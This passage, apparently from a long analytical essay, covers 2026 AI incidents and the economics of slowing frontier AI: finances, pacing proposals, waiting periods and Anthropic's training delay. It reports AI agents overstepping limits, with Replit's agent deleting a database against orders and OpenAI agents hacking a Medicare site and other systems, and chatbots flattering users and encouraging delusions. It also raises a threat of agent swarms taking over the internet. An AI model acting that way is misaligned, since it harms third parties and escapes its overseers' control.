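| An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare website, June 2026 | An outsider | An apology and a task force, with no announced fine | Australia plans a regulator with power to impose penalties |

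The Replit incident is the closest to what Hanson describes. Replit's agent deleted the database although the customer, a software investor, had told it to change nothing. The customer noticed at once, complained in public and could have switched to a competitor. The head of Replit apologised, and the company began changing its product within days.

OpenAI also withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT quickly, but customers had helped create the problem. The company had begun training the model partly on users' ratings of its answers. People who tried the new version in tests liked it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind that episode, and so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers. People can enjoy using a chatbot that agrees with everything, and someone whose delusions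 it encourages may notice the harm only after others do.

Character.AI's teenage users were not leaving in large numbers either. After parents sued and regulators and legislators took an interest, the company gave up these users, who made up less than a tenth of the total. A business that depended mainly on teenagers would have found that decision much harder.

Families have sued OpenAI too. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. State attorneys general have since sued over harm to users. No court has decided whether the states' allegations are true. If the states win, OpenAI will bear the cost years after some of the harm occurred, although the threat of such suits may already have influenced its decisions.

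Customers of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got what they asked for when they used it to undress women and children in photographs. The harm fell on the people in the photographs, who had no business with xAI to withdraw. The company first limited image-making on the social network X to paying subscribers, who could still use the harmful feature. It imposed wider restrictions several days later, when Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and British and American officials were investigating. During the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, although its investors had probably committed the money earlier.

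According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent that broke into the Australian website was an internal OpenAI agent, not a product, and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. On 19 June it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics site for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The incident fits Dafoe's distinction well. OpenAI had put its usual safeguards on the models that customers use, while the risk from this agent fell on Services Australia, the government agency that owned the website.

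OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. No customer had complained and the agency had not noticed the breach, so the public might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not looked for it and reported it. OpenAI deserves credit for that, even though its report came nearly three months late.

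The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law.

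The larger cost to AI companies may come from new rules. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says the breach led to closer scrutiny of data centre approvals, which AI companies need to expand there. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plan for a safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report security incidents rapidly. Officials have also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. If parliament passes these measures, AI companies will have a financial reason to protect Australians who have never bought anything from them.

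## Frontier AI: investors, rivals and attempts to slow down

Whatever penalties Australia adopts, how fast AI companies build more capable systems depends mainly on how much customers and investors will pay. In 2026 customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's running costs, while OpenAI spent almost three times what its customers paid.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Nolan (2026) reports on Anthropic's latest accounts in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The most recent comparable figures for OpenAI cover the quarter before and come from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

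| | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $11.5 billion | $17 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% |
| Operating result | Profit | Loss of $0.57 billion | Loss of $12.3 billion |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | Just under $1 | $1.03 | $2.84 |

OpenAI would fail the profit-and-loss test if customers were its only source of money. It continues because investors expect far more revenue later. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has signed computing deals that assume it will one day take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Part of its loss comes from paying employees in shares, so they are also betting on higher revenue.

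Anthropic returned to a loss because its computing costs rose faster than its sales. Figures from Sacra, a research firm, imply that it spent about $5.5 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and $9.9 billion in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. Such notes become a bigger liability when the company's shares are worth more, so most of the loss probably reflects investors' optimism.

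The larger financial pressure comes from Anthropic's spending commitments. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts its commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, so without further growth the coming year's commitments would use up all of its revenue. Anthropic would presumably owe most of this money even if it slowed down, which would make slowing down expensive.

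### What investors weigh

Investors became more nervous about AI in the autumn of 2026. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, reports that the S&P 500 fell 3.1 percent and the Nasdaq 3.8 percent in November, their worst November since 2008. It attributes the fall to doubts about the returns on AI investment, uncertainty about the management of the chip maker Nvidia and a possible rise in interest rates. Reuters reported that month that investors also worried about financing and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. None of these concerns is about how dangerous the technology is.

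Suppose a new model costs $24 billion to train and will bring in $30 billion one year later. Investors who want a 20 percent return value that income at $25 billion today and fund the model. If a falling market leads them to want 30 percent, they value it at about $23 billion and refuse, however safe the model is.

Investors do count a disaster that would ruin the company, but only as a loss of their own money. A 5 percent chance of such a disaster would lower the expected income to $28.5 billion, which is worth $23.75 billion now, so even the calmer investors would refuse to invest. A 5 percent chance that customers dislike the model and buy nothing would affect their decision just as much, even if the disaster would also kill a million people.

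A shortage of money could therefore slow dangerous work only by luck, and it could also make the work more dangerous. A company that spends $5 billion more than it earns each quarter and has $15 billion in the bank can test a finished model for nine months before releasing it. If it has only $5 billion left and nobody will lend to it, it must start selling the model within three months. It will also be tempted to cut work that won't bring in revenue soon, including research that mainly protects people outside the company.

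The squeeze had not reached Anthropic by the end of November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering that month, the most ever raised in one and enough to pay the coming year's commitments. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, while the main American indexes hit seven-month lows. OpenAI, which has much larger losses and has also been preparing to list, would suffer sooner if investors lost confidence.

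### Why AI is a hard case for markets

James Miller, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, argues that markets are even worse at restraining the risk of extinction from AI than at restraining ordinary pollution. He starts with a noisy bakery, whose neighbours can bargain with the owner, much as Coase described. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, too many people are affected for bargaining to work, but the city government can step in. Global pollution is harder to control because no single government has authority over all the polluters. If the damage also comes much later, politicians have little reason to act before the next election. With AI, people disagree about whether there will be any damage, and few politicians understand the technology well enough to judge, while the companies can hope for trillions of dollars in profit.

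Miller concludes that firms could keep racing even if everyone involved believed they were heading for extinction and would give up a lot of money to avoid it. A firm replaces an engineer who quits, and its rivals overtake it if it slows down. This excuses the engineer more than the chief executive, who can redirect the whole company's budget. The argument depends on the risk being large. Someone who agrees with Robin Hanson that AI companies will mostly pay for their own mistakes could accept everything Miller writes about pollution and still not worry about AI.

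As one remedy, Miller considers letting AI firms collude, which competition law normally forbids. They would charge more and innovate less, which he thinks might be better than an unrestrained race. But each firm would be tempted to break the agreement in secret, and Miller admits that the group might become dangerously powerful if the agreement held.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI's risks, because competition rewards speed and developers do not pay for all the harm they may cause. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines which customers will demand safety. It expects businesses and governments to avoid risk more than consumers do, since consumers often can't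 judge a product and their use of it may endanger others. If a company uses its best AI internally, no outside customer checks it and the government may not know what is happening.

Anthropic sells mostly to the more cautious customers. By Sacra's count, 74 percent of its revenue in the year to September 2026 came from about 11,900 customers that each paid it at least $100,000. Such customers will complain if Claude, Anthropic's AI, makes mistakes in their accounts. They have much less reason to care how Anthropic uses an unreleased model to build the next one, although many people in the industry consider that the most dangerous use.

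CNAS recommends that companies tell the government about severe risks from their internal use of AI, and that Congress clarify in advance who is liable for harm. It also suggests encouraging AI insurance, using government purchases to reward safe products, and telling companies when competition law lets them cooperate on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, but does not think liability can ensure safety without regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

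### Restraint before the autumn of 2026

In 2022, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November and became the best-known AI company in the world. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei later said that waiting had real commercial consequences. The decision may have delayed the AI race by a few months but didn't prevent it.

In January 2026 the heads of two leading developers said they would prefer to go slower if others did the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Amodei said he could not slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries. These statements did not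 require either company to slow down, because the conditions were nowhere near being met.

In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies made a similar point in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it deliberately. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the objections that soon followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves.

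Both companies did pause some training later that summer, and Fortune reported that some people in the industry credited the letter. But each had just had trouble with its own AI agents, and both asked METR, the outside testing organisation, to review what had gone wrong. One popular commentator hoped that next time they would act before losing control of anything. The episode shows that rivals can pause at about the same time when both have had trouble with their own systems, but it is weak evidence that either would pause because the other had.

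### Inspection without a speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. First, around that summer, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, apparently to help one another succeed. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

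He proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government help, partly because of competition law.

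*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both responded favourably. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, the government advocated industry-wide measures similar to the evaluators. Inspection takes up some staff time and reduces a company's secrecy, but it hardly slows the company down, and support for inspection spread within weeks.

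The accord does not limit speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. Its safety audits could still prepare the way for a limit by letting companies check that their rivals are slowing down too. But a company that passes its audit may conclude that it can safely go faster.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company might extend it.

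*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, reached a very different estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the six-week wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the wait, so the training run will start later but with better techniques.

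Both estimates may be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic could lose up to six weeks of sales from its next model while its research falls only days behind. It has promised to spend an average of about $8 billion on computing every six weeks over the coming year, but the delay wastes much less than that because it can still use those computers to serve customers and run smaller experiments. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic is still paying a good deal for very little extra time.

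Amodei also announced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. The table compares their results with the project's median estimates for two earlier milestones.

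| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

A short wait delays progress more than the single six-week postponement because it applies to every new AI model. The total delay is still modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all come from one model of AI progress, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm that the model is correct.

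In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A 60-day wait would provide only a fraction of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the new measures to slowing down to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more favourable, pointing to the researchers Anthropic was moving to safety work. That is a fair point, because estimates of delay leave out whatever those researchers may discover.

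### How investors and rivals responded

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher after the announcement and closed nearly 16 percent up, which according to 정 added $190 billion to the company's value. If investors had raised the price because of the delay, this would be striking evidence that markets can reward restraint.

There are several other explanations. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by around 10 percent. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, which may have attracted bargain hunters. The delay was also partly old news, because Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new frontier model for more than a month (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training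 by More Than a Month*, 2026). The shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, which was too short a period to calculate a reliable abnormal return.

The announcement did not frighten investors much, but a delay of a year might. Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its growth, and that its directors must weigh its public purpose as well as profit. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company has authority over some board seats. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that business pressure would not set the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Only a choice between a long delay and keeping up with competitors would properly test that promise.

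As of early December, rivals have had less than a week to respond, so it is too soon to know whether any will match the delay. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI also wants to pace itself. OpenAI would find a delay harder to afford, since it spent $12.3 billion more than it took in as revenue in the second quarter.

### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Critics suspect that AI companies call for a slowdown when they are ahead. Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when it proposed that all developers slow down. Amodei gave the critics' suspicion some support by writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial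 advantage".

Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. If every company must spend $50 million a year on evaluators, the cost is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue but 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $500 million. A ban on training larger models would also preserve the current ranking, because nobody could overtake the leader with a better model. Amodei's waiting period should instead help rivals catch up, because it applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The leader must wait, while a company that is behind can continue.

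A rule can benefit an established company and still be worth having, as with the DNA manufacturers who want their competitors to screen orders. Karpf objects mainly to who would write the rule, and Amodei partly answers him in his second essay by calling for legislation and a qualified government agency. The companies will still have great influence over such a law because they know more about the technology than legislators do.

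### Whether a careful leader helps

Anthropic's main defence of taking part in the AI race is that AI will be safer if a careful company is among the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which market pressure spreads safe practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

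Counterparties can restrain a firm this way because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about strangers. It probably works best for practices that hurt a firm less than losing good recruits would, such as publishing risk reports. A company is unlikely to give up a year's lead to attract recruits. Mowshowitz also worries that some candidates praise a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

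Amodei accepts that a careful leader speeds up the race. Suppose a careless company would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one a 5 percent chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 12.5 percent. But if its arrival made both companies hurry, and this raised each one's risk by 60 percent, to 32 and 8 percent, the average would return to 20 percent and the careful company would not have reduced the risk. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, so neither side can settle the argument with this kind of calculation.

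Many people who worry about AI no longer believe that Anthropic makes it safer. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate. Amodei replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

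### China and other governments

Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that the leading American models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies adopted a 60-day wait and they lost about four months, the lead would shrink to between two and eight months. It would shrink less if Chinese developers rely on copying American advances, because they would slow down too. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

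Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead over China. They would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei prefers to keep building carefully while governments talk. He has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, but the hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

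The US government also adds to the pressure to develop AI quickly. CNAS notes that the United States already uses AI in military operations and has a strategic interest in staying ahead, which may lead it to neglect safety. A rule that made dangerous AI unprofitable for American companies would not remove that interest. A government that believes it is in an arms race can fund a system that no customer or investor would, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.
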